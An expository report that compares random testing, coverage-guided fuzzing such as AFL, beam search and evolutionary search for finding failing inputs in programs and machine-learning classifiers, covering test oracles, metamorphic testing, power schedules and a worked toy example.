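# Fuzzing, beam search and evolutionary search for finding failures in software and learned systems: how they compare

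## What a search for failures consists of

Fuzzing, beam search and evolutionary search are ways of finding inputs that make a program or a trained model fail. A tester cannot run every possible input. Even a four-byte file has more than four billion possible contents, and nobody could list every rewording of an English paragraph. The tester therefore needs a procedure for choosing which inputs to run, and the three methods use different procedures.

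*The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) traces the word "fuzz" to 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues used it for a program that fed random characters to other programs. Beam search and evolutionary search are general methods that testers borrowed from elsewhere in computing. Security engineers mostly use fuzzing to find crashes in ordinary software, while machine-learning researchers use all three methods on classifiers, driving systems and language models. The two groups use different names for the same things, which hides how much the methods have in common.

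### The parts that every search shares

Every search has a target, which is the program or trained model under test, and a space of inputs that the target could receive. The search usually begins from a starting input, a valid file or sentence that fuzzing papers call a seed. It moves through the space by applying operators, each of which is one defined change to an input, such as flipping a byte, swapping a word for a synonym or blurring an image. An ordered list of operators applied to the starting input is called an operator sequence.

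A validity check throws out inputs that would make an unfair test. The oracle is the rule for deciding whether the target's behaviour on an input counts as a failure. The score is a number or signal, short of an actual failure, used to choose which inputs to keep. The budget is how many times the search may run the target, or how long it may take.

| Part | A parser of image files | A classifier of film reviews |
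|---|---|---|
| Starting input | a well-formed image file | a review that the classifier labels correctly |
| Operators | flip a bit, add a small number to a value, delete a block | replace a word with a near-synonym |
| Validity check | usually none | the new text keeps the old meaning and is grammatical |
| Oracle | the parser crashed | the label changed |
| Score | the input reached new code | the classifier's confidence in the right label fell |
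| Budget | runs of the parser | queries to the classifier |

Researchers who study language classifiers call such a search an attack. *TextAttack* (2020), a software library of attacks, builds each one from a goal function (the oracle), constraints (the validity check), a transformation (the operators) and a search method. A user can replace beam search with a genetic algorithm, a common form of evolutionary search, without changing the other three parts. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space by the operators and constraints, which together determine which texts a search can reach. The search algorithm then looks for failing texts within that space.

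Comparisons mislead when these parts change together. TextFooler and GeneticAttack both replace words with synonyms, the first by a greedy rule and the second by a genetic algorithm, and TextFooler had the higher published success rate. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ran both search methods under the same constraints and found that the genetic algorithm had the higher success rate, and that TextFooler's lead had come from a laxer validity check.

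### Why a crash is easy to judge and a changed label is hard

If a parser crashes on a file, a tester can tell that it has failed without knowing the correct output. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call this kind of check an implicit oracle. It requires no specification or knowledge of the subject, and it works for nearly all programs, though they list exceptions such as systems whose purpose is to find crashes. The operating system reports the crash, so the check takes almost no extra work. Whether the file is valid hardly matters, because a parser should reject a broken file with an error message.

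This oracle misses some failures. Manès and colleagues give the example of a memory error that overwrites a pointer with another valid address, after which the program may finish and return a wrong result. Testers therefore often compile the target with a sanitizer, extra code that checks for illegal operations during the run and stops the program when it finds one. AddressSanitizer, which looks for memory errors, slows a program by 73% on average, so a search with a fixed time limit can run fewer tests.

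Barr and colleagues formalise the two ways a tester's oracle can be wrong by comparing it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. The tester's oracle is sound if every behaviour it accepts is one that the ground truth accepts, and complete if it accepts every behaviour that the ground truth accepts. The crash oracle is nearly complete, because correct behaviour rarely involves a crash. It is far from sound, because it accepts any wrong answer that doesn't come with a crash. A tester can therefore rely on the crashes it reports but can conclude little when it reports none.

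Morris and colleagues give the example of a film review, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which a classifier built on the language model BERT correctly labels negative. Changing "film" to "films" makes the label positive. A person sees the mistake at once, but a testing program has difficulty detecting it because nothing crashed, the classifier returned one of its two permitted labels, and no list of correct answers contains a sentence the search has just generated. In *Machine Learning Testing*, Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) connect this difficulty to the purpose of learned systems, which people build to answer questions that do not yet have a recorded answer.

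The usual way round this is metamorphic testing, which compares the target's outputs on related inputs. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a rule that fits the case: swapping a word for its synonym should not change the predicted sentiment. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such rules as an implication between two relations:

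```
Ri(x1, x2)  ⇒  Ro(f(x1), f(x2))
```

Here f is the target, Ri is "x2 is x1 with a synonym swapped in", and Ro is "the two labels are equal". The oracle reports a failure when Ri is true and Ro is false.

The verdict then depends on whether the original and altered texts mean the same thing, which no program can check reliably. TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label went from positive to negative. An oracle that assumes the meaning is unchanged counts this as a failure, although the new label is reasonable. When Morris and colleagues tightened the checks on meaning and grammar until the checks agreed with human judges, the attack's success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

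That drop probably overstates the oracle's error, since a text can lose some of its meaning and keep its label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews, some altered by one of nine attacks. The participants gave the original label to 88.78% of the unaltered texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. For TextFooler the share was 85.9%, not significantly below that for the unaltered texts. For two other attacks it was 55.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. So the same oracle can be tolerable with one set of operators and useless with another.

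Cho and colleagues found a similar rate of false alarms with larger models. They applied 36 metamorphic rules to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 and checked 967 reported violations by hand. On average, 62% were real failures. Most often, false alarms occurred because an operator changed the text too much or too little, as when a simulated typing error turned "capital" into "apitpul". All three models are old, but the share of false alarms was about the same for each, and testing a newer model would not fix a bad operator. The rules also missed failures. In about 27% of all pairs, the first answer was wrong but the rule still held, probably because the second answer was wrong in the same way. This oracle is therefore neither sound nor complete by the definitions of Barr and colleagues.

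Validity is difficult to check for images. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but an image classifier accepts any array of the right shape, so an animal classifier shown a car still returns an animal. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person can confidently give it one of the labels in the domain. Whether the original label still applies is a separate question. If the operators turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, the image is still a valid digit, and a classifier that answers "8" is correct. Automated validators passed 84% of the images from five generators and agreed with human judgement 78% of the time. Some valid images no longer matched their expected label.

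A search makes all this worse because it looks for inputs on which the label changes, and changing what an input means is one sure way to change the label.

### What each method keeps

Once the other parts are fixed, the methods differ in very few lines. All of them fit this loop:

```
kept = starting inputs, if any
repeat until the budget runs out:
    batch = PROPOSE(kept)
    for each valid x in batch:
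        run the target on x
        if the oracle reports a failure: save x
    kept = KEEP(kept, batch)
```

| | Random generation | Coverage-guided fuzzing | Beam search | Evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `PROPOSE` | `x = random input` | `x = mutate(pick(kept))` | `for s in kept, for each operator: x = operator(s)` | `x = mutate(recombine(parent1, parent2))` |
| `KEEP` | `nothing` | `kept + x, if x reached new code` | `best b of batch, by score` | `n of kept + batch, favouring high scores` |

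Random generation produces each input without using the results of earlier runs. The same is true of a tool that repeatedly mutates a fixed set of starting inputs. Manès and colleagues put Radamsa, a widely used mutation tool, in this class.

Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps a corpus of inputs to mutate further. It adds an input if the input makes the target run code that no earlier input reached, whether or not it is closer to a failure. Beam search ranks its candidates, keeps the best b (the beam width), and permanently discards the rest. It stores each remaining candidate with the sequence of operators that produced it. Evolutionary search keeps a population of n inputs and combines two parents to make each new one, so it can join useful pieces that arose separately.

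Another option is to leave `KEEP` unchanged and write a better `PROPOSE`, for example one that builds files from a grammar so that the parser does not reject them at the first byte. Any of the four methods can use such a generator.

The names overlap in the literature. Coverage-guided fuzzing is a simple evolutionary method, and Manès and colleagues describe it that way. Mutation supplies the variation, and reaching a new branch of the program serves as fitness. AFL, one of the best-known fuzzers of this kind, also performs a sort of recombination by copying a block of one saved input into another. Beam search resembles an evolutionary search without recombination that keeps only the top b candidates.

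The methods differ most clearly in their rule for keeping inputs, so this report defines them by that rule. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps any input that reaches new code. Evolutionary search keeps a population and recombines its members, using a score that measures progress toward a goal. Beam search keeps the best b inputs without recombining them. This report uses "fuzzing" alone to cover both random generation and coverage-guided fuzzing.

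### A toy program with one failing input

A very small target program lets us measure how much work each method takes. It reads exactly four bytes, crashes if they spell `BUG!`, and comes in two versions.

```
Version A                          Version B

if x[0] == 'B':                    if x == "BUG!":
    if x[1] == 'U':                    crash()
        if x[2] == 'G':
            if x[3] == '!':
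                crash()
```

Each byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴ = 4,294,967,296 inputs, and in both versions exactly one fails. The starting input is four zero bytes. The only operator overwrites one byte with a chosen value, which gives 4 × 256 = 1,024 possible changes at each step. Reaching the crash from the starting input takes at least four steps.

The versions differ only in what a run shows before the crash. In version A, an input that begins with `B` reaches the second comparison, one that begins with `BU` reaches the third, and so on. A score from 0 to 4, the number of matching bytes at the front, can therefore be computed from the code that ran. In version B, `BUG?` and `zzzz` produce identical runs, and every input that doesn't cause the crash gets the same score.

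Both versions have counterparts in real software. Manès and colleagues use a single comparison with a 32-bit number to show why random inputs rarely get past such a test. They also describe a tool, laf-intel, that splits a comparison of several bytes into separate branches, which in effect turns version B into version A. The number of executions each method needs on the two versions is given with the case for that method. Because the toy example has a perfect oracle and only one way to fail, it can show how many executions a method needs, but not how many false alarms it raises or how varied the failures it finds are.

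### Three measures, and three things called coverage

Sample efficiency is the number of failures found per execution of the target. Breadth is the share of all failing inputs, or the number of distinct kinds of failure, that a search has found. A fuzzer that saves a thousand crashing files in relatively few executions has high sample efficiency, but if one faulty line causes all the crashes, its breadth is low because it has found only one bug.

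Reproducibility can mean that a saved input fails again, or that a second run of the whole search finds the same failures. A simple parser will usually fail again on the same input, but a language model may not. Cho and colleagues ran 99,099 failing pairs nine more times, and only 28% failed in all ten runs.

People often say "coverage" when they mean breadth, but the word has two technical senses. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. In version B of the toy, any one input runs everything except the crash line, so code coverage is high while breadth is still zero. Code coverage is even less informative for a neural network, because the network does much the same arithmetic on every input and a single image runs nearly all the code.

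Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of a network's units, or of their value ranges, that the tests have activated. Riccio and Tonella describe two generators, DeepXplore and DLFuzz, that are designed to raise neuron coverage while searching for wrong answers. They also cite earlier work in which invalid inputs affected neuron coverage figures, so a high figure may come partly from images that no person could label. Both kinds of coverage measure how much of the target the tests have exercised, and a search can use either as a score. Breadth counts failures, and a tester can measure it exactly only when all the failing inputs are known, as in the toy program.

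## The case for random generation

Random generation carries no information from one run to the next. Glenford Myers called it "probably the poorest methodology of all" in a 1979 textbook, quoted in Meyer's *Testing insights* (2011). The case for it rests on the bugs it has found in programs that people had used for years, and on a simple probability argument that no longer holds once a search learns from its own results.

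### Random characters against Unix utilities

Miller, Fredriksen and So ran the first fuzz study, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), after one of them logged on to his workstation from home during a storm and noise on the telephone line crashed the programs he was using by adding stray characters to his commands. Their `fuzz` program generated a stream of random characters, and a second program passed it to interactive utilities such as text editors, which expect a terminal. They varied the stream's length from 1,000 to 100,000 bytes and whether it included control characters and zero bytes. They counted a utility as failing if it crashed or hung, but did not check whether its output was correct.

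"An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities" (1990) reports random-input tests of 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs, on seven versions of Unix. Only one program was run on one of the versions. On each of the other six, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities tested crashed or hung. Some of these systems had been through commercial product testing. One of the bugs came from the same programming habit that had created a security hole used by the Internet worm of 1988.

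Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the work five years later in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) and found that every system they could compare had improved noticeably but still failed at significant rates. In *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing* (2021), Miller, Zhang and Heymann ran updated versions of the same tools on three current systems.

| System | Utilities tested | Crashed or hung | Rate in an earlier study |
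|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74 | 9 (12%) | 9% (1995) |
| MacOS | 76 | 12 (16%) | 7% (2006) |
| FreeBSD | 78 | 15 (19%) | none given |

Larger inputs account for at least part of the rise. The earlier studies used inputs of at most 100 kilobytes, while the new one used inputs of up to about 100 megabytes, and three of the nine Linux failures needed more than the old maximum. Without those three, the Linux rate is 8%, about what it was in 1995. The set of utilities had also changed. Still, some of the bugs were very old. An unchecked buffer in `ctags`, which indexes source code, and a crash in the command shell `zsh` both dated from 1994.

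Hangs are a cruder test oracle than crashes. The testers stopped any program still running after 300 seconds and counted it as hung. Three of 14 utilities rewritten in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, failed this way, but two of them were only extremely slow on a very large file.

None of this required source code, a description of the file format or a starting input. Miller and colleagues concede that a developer testing one program should set up a more advanced fuzzer. But they wanted to survey a large body of software, and for that it is hard to improve on a tool that works on every program right away.

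### The chance of hitting a failure

Let p be the probability that one randomly drawn input makes the target fail. One run misses with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and therefore

```
P(at least one failure in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

Suppose that one input in a million fails. The average wait for a failure is a million runs, and a tester who stops there has a 63% chance of having seen one. To raise the chance to 95%, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

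```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 2,996,000
```

About three million runs are enough, which takes five minutes at 10,000 runs a second. Many real bugs are far easier to trigger. In the 2020 tests, the utility `look`, which finds lines in a file that begin with a given string, hung on any file whose first byte was zero. A generator that picks evenly among the 256 byte values produces such a file once in 256 attempts on average, so 766 files give a 95% chance of finding the bug.

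The formula can also be turned round, to say something about a target that never failed. Suppose that n runs all pass. If p were as high as 3/n, so long a series of passes would have had only about a 5% chance of happening:

```
(1 − 3/n)^n ≈ e^(−3) ≈ 0.05
```

If n random runs all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. Three million passing runs put it below about one in a million. If a company draws 300 questions at random from those its customers ask a chatbot, and every answer is acceptable, the failure rate is below about 1% with the same confidence. The bound holds even if the chatbot's answers to the same question vary, as long as every run is a fresh random draw. In that case, p averages over the chatbot's randomness as well as over the questions.

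The bound covers only the inputs that the generator tends to produce and the failures that the oracle can detect. If three million random byte strings fail to crash an XML parser, that is weak evidence about how it handles real documents, because almost none of the strings is valid XML. A low failure rate also doesn't show that a program is correct. After three million tests without a failure, the 3/n bound still allows a bug that one input in ten million would trigger. Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, sought the stronger result and proposed a theory of how many test points guarantee a correct program with a given probability.

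### What independence buys

When some runs fail, the tester can estimate p by dividing failures by runs. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average, however the failures are arranged among the inputs. Forty failures in a million runs give an estimate of 40 per million, with a 95% margin of about 12 either way. If the generator draws inputs as users would send them, p is the failure rate that users will see. Huang, Sun and colleagues remark in *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) that random testing may be the only approach testers use both to estimate reliability and to look for bugs.

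A guided search doesn't provide an estimate of how often users' inputs would fail, because it deliberately concentrates its runs near inputs that looked promising. For example, 5% of its inputs might fail when only one in a million of the users' inputs would. Correcting for this bias would require knowing how likely the search was to generate each input, which depends on everything it had found before.

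Independence also makes it easy to use many machines. A hundred machines, each with its own random seed, can do a hundred times as many runs as one without exchanging results. If one breaks down, the tester loses only its share of the runs. Guided searches must share the inputs they keep or risk repeating one another's work. Random seeds also let testers regenerate inputs without having stored them. The original `fuzz` program, for example, let the user set the seed for its stream of characters.

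### When a cheap random tester wins

The number of failures a search finds per second is its number of runs per second multiplied by the chance that a run fails. Suppose a random generator does 10,000 runs a second and one random input in a million makes the target fail. It then finds a failure every 100 seconds on average. A guided search that spends an extra 0.9 milliseconds per run recording results and choosing what to mutate does only 1,000 runs a second. To find failures faster than the random generator, it must raise the failure rate more than tenfold, to above one input in 100,000.

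That factor of ten depends on the target running in a tenth of a millisecond. For a driving simulator or a language model that needs two seconds per run, the same 0.9 milliseconds adds less than 0.05% to the time, so almost any improvement in the hit rate makes up for it. Speed is therefore a strong reason to use random generation on small parsers, but almost no reason to use it on slow learned systems.

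Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, compare random testing with an idealized systematic tester. They divide the input space into k partitions, so that within each one either every input reveals the same error or none does. The systematic tester runs one input from each partition, in random order, and never visits a partition twice. Given enough time, it can prove the program correct, which no real tool can do. Its only disadvantage is that each test takes c times as long as a random test. The random tester chooses inputs without regard to what it has already tested, so more and more of its tests fall in partitions it has already visited.

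Even so, the random tester covers more at first. With 100 partitions of equal size and c = 2, after 80 units of time it has visited partitions that contain 55% of all inputs, compared with 40% for the systematic tester. Both reach 80% at 160 units. The systematic tester has visited every partition by 200 units, when the random tester still has about 13% left to visit.

Böhme and Paul call the share of inputs in visited partitions the degree of confidence, x. They derive a limit on c, beyond which the random tester should reach x first whatever the program:

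```
c_max ≈ 1 / (e·x·(1 − x))        for x of about 0.63 or more
```

At x = 0.9 the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test that takes longer than 41 milliseconds is less efficient. The limit favours systematic testing because it has to hold for every possible program. With equal partitions, the two methods are equally efficient when a systematic test takes about −ln(1 − x)/x times as long as a random one, which is 2.6 times at x = 0.9. In the simulations at x = 0.99, the actual ratio at which they were equally efficient never exceeded 7, whereas the general limit is 37.

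Those figures concern confidence. When the aim is to find as many errors as possible in a fixed time, the result depends heavily on partition sizes. Böhme and Paul also simulated an input space with a few huge partitions and a great many tiny ones, most of them smaller than a millionth of the whole. After 10,000 tests the random tester had found fewer than 3 of the 20 errors on average, and a systematic tester could be 100 times slower and still match it. They had made small partitions more likely to contain errors, which puts random testing at a disadvantage. But a parser's input space is probably closer to this than to equal partitions, since it has one enormous partition of files that the parser rejects at once and many small ones that get past its checks.

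They propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches to systematic testing when the expected wait for a new partition exceeds the time one systematic test takes. If the partitions are equal in size and a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one (c = 5), the switch happens once random testing has visited 80% of the partitions. In the simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods and often beat both. The ideal systematic tester in this model knows where every partition lies, so how real guided tools compare with random ones has to be measured.

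### The toy program

If only one of the toy program's 4.3 billion inputs causes a failure, random generation needs about 4.3 billion runs on average to find it, and 12.9 billion for a 95% chance of finding it. At 10,000 runs a second, those take about 5 days and 15 days.

Random generation takes the same number of runs on average for both versions of the program, but for different reasons. In version A, the generator throws away useful information because it discards `BUG?` just as it discards `zzzz`. In version B, neither input gives any useful information, so no rule for keeping inputs would help. Trying every input in order without repeats would halve the average number of runs, and a tester who sees only those runs can't do better. Random generation is therefore close to the best choice for version B but a very bad one for version A.

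Adding machines doesn't solve the problem. A hundred of them would cut the five days to 72 minutes, but each extra byte in the secret word multiplies the work by 256, so the same hundred machines would need about 580,000 years for an eight-byte word.

Miller's group ran into this kind of barrier in 1995, when it sent random bytes to X Window System applications. Most tests never got past the code that processes the message protocol. When the group gave its random messages valid fields, the tests got further into the programs, which supports using better generators.

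### Spreading the inputs out

Adaptive random testing is an attempt to improve on blind draws without looking inside the target. It assumes that failing inputs lie close together. Huang and colleagues trace the assumption to researchers in several fields who independently observed that failures form contiguous strips or blocks in the input space more often than isolated points. If so, the neighbours of an input that passed will probably pass too, and the tester should look somewhere else. The original version of the method chooses each test like this:

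```
draw k random candidates
for each candidate, find the distance to the nearest input already run
run the candidate for which this distance is greatest
```

Unlike plain random generation, the method has to store every input it has run. Each choice also depends on the earlier ones, so the tester loses the 3/n bound and the unbiased estimate of the failure rate. After n runs, choosing the next input from k candidates requires computing k × n distances, so the total grows with the square of the number of runs. With 10 candidates per choice, 100,000 runs require about 50 billion distances, which would take 14 hours at a million distances a second. The random generator from the earlier example makes its 100,000 runs in ten seconds.

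Arcuri and Briand (2011) made this their main criticism in *Adaptive random testing*. Earlier papers had judged the method by the average number of executions before the first failure, which leaves out the time spent computing distances. They had also used simulations or programs with unreasonably high failure rates. A high failure rate makes the method look better because the search ends before it has to compute many distances. Arcuri and Briand ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs to which they had added faults. On a small, much-studied program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures in a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even with a small, fixed number of tests, where the time spent computing distances matters least, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than random testing to find a failure.

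Meyer, whose group had published a version of the method for object-oriented programs, accepted part of the criticism. His group had reported that the method needed significantly fewer tests in most cases but took on average 1.6 times as long to find the first fault, and he agreed that time was the better measure. But he objected to the artificial faults, because changing a "+" to a "−" does not reproduce the errors of logic that programmers really make. This objection has some merit, since real faults might form larger or more compact regions than artificial ones, in which case spreading the inputs out would save more executions. However, the time needed to compute the distances would stay the same.

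*Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) proposes reducing that overhead with an approximate search for the nearest earlier input. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) point out in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications* that the overhead also stops mattering when each run of the target is slow. They tested 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions to a language model with blanks for the user's data, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. For each template, they studied how to order a pool of up to 1,000 inputs with known answers. Their method picks the input furthest from those that have already passed. It ignores the ones that failed, on the theory that a developer revising a prompt benefits from seeing several similar failures.

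They scored each order from 0 to 100 by how early the failures came. Orders based on how well two texts compress together scored 7.24% higher on average than random orders. This modest gain varied widely between tasks. On a task about following directions, the score was 82.6, against 48.3 for random order. On a logical-deduction task, random order did better, scoring 49.9 against 35.6.

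## The case for coverage-guided fuzzing

A coverage-guided fuzzer builds on inputs that reached new code, so it can assemble a failing input one piece at a time, while a random generator has to produce all the pieces at once. However, the tester can no longer use the 3/n bound on the failure rate.

AFL++'s *Historical Notes* trace the idea to 2007 experiments by Tavis Ormandy, who used coverage to pick the best test files from a large collection and then fuzzed them. Michał Zalewski's American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), released in 2013, similarly uses coverage to select among the inputs it generates as it runs. A community of developers now maintains its successor, AFL++.

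### How AFL works

When the tester compiles the target, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point. This is called instrumentation. Each branch point gets a random number, fixed at compile time, and the inserted code uses these numbers to count jumps in a 64-kilobyte table:

```
cell = here XOR previous
table[cell] = table[cell] + 1
previous = here, shifted right by one bit
```

Each cell stands for an edge, a jump from one block of code to another. Because of the shift, a jump from A to B gets a different cell from a jump from B to A. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, which describe the original AFL, explain that recording edges gives more information than recording blocks. For example, runs through A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E visit the same blocks but use different edges. Two edges sometimes share a cell, which can hide a new edge. This affects about 7% of edges in a program with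 10,000 branch points and 30% in one with 50,000. But the small table lets the fuzzer check each run in microseconds, far less than the 0.9 milliseconds of overhead assumed in the earlier comparison with random generation.

The main loop is short:

```
corpus = starting inputs
repeat until the budget runs out:
    t = choose an input from the corpus
    n = decide how many mutants to make from t
    repeat n times:
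        x = mutate(t)
        run the target on x and read the table
        if x crashed: save x as a failure
        else if x reached a new edge or hit-count range:
            add x to the corpus
```

A hit count is how many times a run used an edge. AFL sorts these counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It keeps an input that uses an edge twice if that edge had never been used more than once in a run. It ignores the difference between 47 and 48 iterations of a loop. Without the ranges, a single loop could fill the corpus with inputs that differ only in how often it repeats.

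The fuzzer adds new inputs to its corpus without replacing the old ones, so it can explore several incompatible features of a file format at once. The corpus usually grows to between 1,000 and 10,000 inputs. Only 10–30% of them were added because they reached a new edge, and the rest because they reached a new hit-count range.

Many of AFL's other features save time. It trims each kept file by deleting blocks of data that don't affect the path through the program. Among the inputs that reach each edge, it favours the one with the best combination of small size and short running time, and it usually skips inputs that aren't favoured for any edge. It also starts the target once and clones the waiting process for each test, which makes fast targets run 1.5 to 2 times as quickly. When several machines work on the same target, each one periodically checks the others' corpora and copies any input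 that adds to its own coverage.

### The toy program

In version A of the toy program, every correct letter opens a new branch. Suppose each mutation replaces one randomly chosen byte with a random value. Starting from four zero bytes, a mutation makes progress only if it picks the first position (a 1 in 4 chance) and writes `B` there (a 1 in 256 chance). That takes 4 × 256 = 1,024 executions on average. The fuzzer keeps the resulting input because it reached the second comparison, and each mutation of that input has the same 1 in 1,024 chance of writing `U` in the second position.

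If the fuzzer always mutates its newest input, it needs 4,096 executions on average to find the four letters. If it samples the corpus evenly, it wastes some mutations on older inputs, which can't get further than the newest one with a single change.

| Letters already correct | Inputs in corpus | Executions for the next letter, newest input only | Executions for the next letter, even sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
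| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 2 | 3 | 1,024 | 3,072 |
| 3 | 4 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Total | | 4,096 | 10,240 |

Random generation's 4.3 billion executions are roughly a million times the total when the fuzzer always mutates the newest input, and 420,000 times the total with even sampling. At 10,000 executions a second, coverage guidance cuts the five-day search to about a second or less. The gap widens with longer words. An eight-letter word, which is out of reach for random generation, would take 16,384 executions with the first method and 73,728 with the second.

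In these calculations, keeping partial successes reduces the work needed by a factor of at least 420,000, and choosing well among the kept inputs reduces it by a further factor of 2.5. Most research on improving AFL has concerned how to choose among the kept inputs.

Coverage guidance has no advantage in Version B. Only the crashing input reaches new code, so the corpus never grows, and a fuzzer that changes one byte at a time can never turn four zeros into `BUG!`. A fuzzer that makes exactly four replacements per mutant must change four different positions, each to the right value. That takes about 46 billion executions on average, nearly eleven times as many as random generation.

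laf-intel solves this problem by splitting the comparison into separate branches. Another remedy is a dictionary of words that the fuzzer can insert whole. AFL can build part of a dictionary itself by detecting when changes to several neighbouring bytes all alter the program's path in the same way, which suggests that the program compares those bytes with a fixed word. This method finds only words that are already present in some input.

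### Blind and guided fuzzing of a real program

The AFL++ documentation also describes a test of the rule for which inputs to keep, run on GNU patch, a program that applies a list of changes to a file. The fuzzer started from a dummy text file and ran with several rules. The blind run, which kept nothing, lasted about as many cycles as the guided ones.

| What the fuzzer kept | Edges reached | Best file it produced |
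|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 265 | the first 4 bytes of a list of changes |
| Inputs that reached a new block | 1,130 | an almost valid list of changes |
| Inputs that reached a new edge | 2,070 | a list with one group of changes |
| Inputs that reached a new edge or hit-count range | 2,597 | a list with four groups of changes |

The dummy file alone reached 163 edges, so blind fuzzing added 102 and AFL's full rule added 2,434. As in the toy calculation, but now in a real parser, the fuzzer gradually matched more of the file format by building on inputs that reached new branches.

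A second experiment began with a valid list of changes and used only a fixed series of simple mutations. Blind fuzzing raised the number of edges from 717 to 1,409, while AFL reached 2,040 and found the only crash. Guidance helped much less when the tester supplied a good starting input, although the restriction on mutations may also have narrowed the gap. Both experiments come from AFL's own documentation and tested a single program.

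The same documentation reports that an older approach, which keeps just one input and evolves it to maximise coverage, did little better than blind fuzzing. A fuzzer that keeps only the best input discards any input that covers less code overall, even though it may contain the beginning of a feature that the best input lacks.

### Choosing which input to mutate

A power schedule decides how many mutants to make from each input in the corpus. In *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) observed that most mutants take the same few paths through a program. When a fuzzer mutates a valid image, perhaps 90% of the mutants take the path that rejects invalid files, compared with what might be 99.999% when it mutates an invalid image.

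If p_ij is the probability that a mutant of the input on path i takes path j, reaching j from i takes 1/p_ij mutants on average. For each letter of the toy program, that is 1,024 mutants. This number is not known in advance, and AFL often makes about 80,000 mutants of an input before moving on, whatever the input. On the toy program, a fuzzer doing this with one-byte changes would find each letter early and then spend the rest of the 80,000 on an input it no longer needed. It would use about 241,000 executions in all, 59 times as many as a fuzzer that always switched to the newest input.

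Their tool, AFLFast, generates few mutants from an input at first, then exponentially more, up to a limit, each time it returns to that input. It also generates more mutants from inputs whose paths few earlier mutants have taken. In GNU binutils, a collection of tools for handling compiled programs, AFLFast found nine previously unreported vulnerabilities. It found six of them about seven times as fast as AFL, and AFL missed the other three in eight 24-hour runs. Böhme and colleagues expect AFL to find those three eventually, because both tools use the same mutation operators and differ only in how they divide fuzzing time among inputs.

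Entropic, a later schedule, measures how varied the behaviour of an input's mutants has been. Böhme, Manès and Cha (2023), in *Boosting Fuzzer Efficiency*, use Shannon's entropy, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals on average:

```
H = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + ... + p_S ln p_S)
```

In the simplest case, p_i is the share of an input's mutants that show behaviour i. If 99% of the mutants take the rejection path and 1% take one other path, H is 0.06. If the mutants split evenly among four paths, H is 1.39, so Entropic chooses that input more often. In a commentary published with the paper, Fraser explains that fuzzers had usually favoured the most recently added inputs. That policy is best on the toy program, but in a real program the newest input may well be another broken file.

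Böhme's patch proposal *Entropic* (2020) reports that, for most programs in a standard test suite, its schedule reached the same coverage in less than half the time. Entropic later became the default in LibFuzzer, the widely used fuzzer for which he proposed the patch.

### Choosing which operators to apply

Once the original AFL has chosen an input, it works through a fixed series of changes, such as flipping each bit in turn. It then moves to a stage called havoc, which makes each mutant by applying a stack of randomly chosen operators. In a sample status screen in AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach*, the fixed series produced 198 new corpus entries in about 7.6 million executions, or 26 per million. Havoc produced 1,903 in 20 million, or 95 per million, even though the fixed series had already found the easiest ones.

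Havoc originally picked all its operators with equal probability. An operator schedule is meant to learn which ones work best on the current target. MOPT does this with particle swarm optimization, in which several candidate sets of probabilities move towards the best ones found so far. *DARWIN* (Jauernig, Jakobovic and colleagues, 2023) argues that MOPT's calculations take too much time and that it has too many settings for the user to tune. It also states that MOPT did not beat AFL, the fuzzer MOPT extends, on FuzzBench, Google's benchmark for fuzzers.

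Their own scheduler, DARWIN, uses a simple evolutionary search to choose operators. Each candidate is a list of 15 switches, one for each operator, and havoc picks at random among those that are on. DARWIN makes four copies of the current list, flips one random switch in each, and tests them during normal fuzzing. Whichever of the five lists leads to the most new paths becomes the next parent. Several such searches can run in parallel from different parents. Havoc still applies the chosen operators in random order, and the case for beam search depends partly on whether that order matters.

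Jauernig and colleagues compared DARWIN, MOPT and AFL on ten programs for 24 hours, with the fixed series of changes turned off. DARWIN reached 6.8% more edges than MOPT on average, but only 1.7% more than AFL. It found significantly more distinct paths than AFL on four programs and significantly fewer on one, with no significant difference on the other five.

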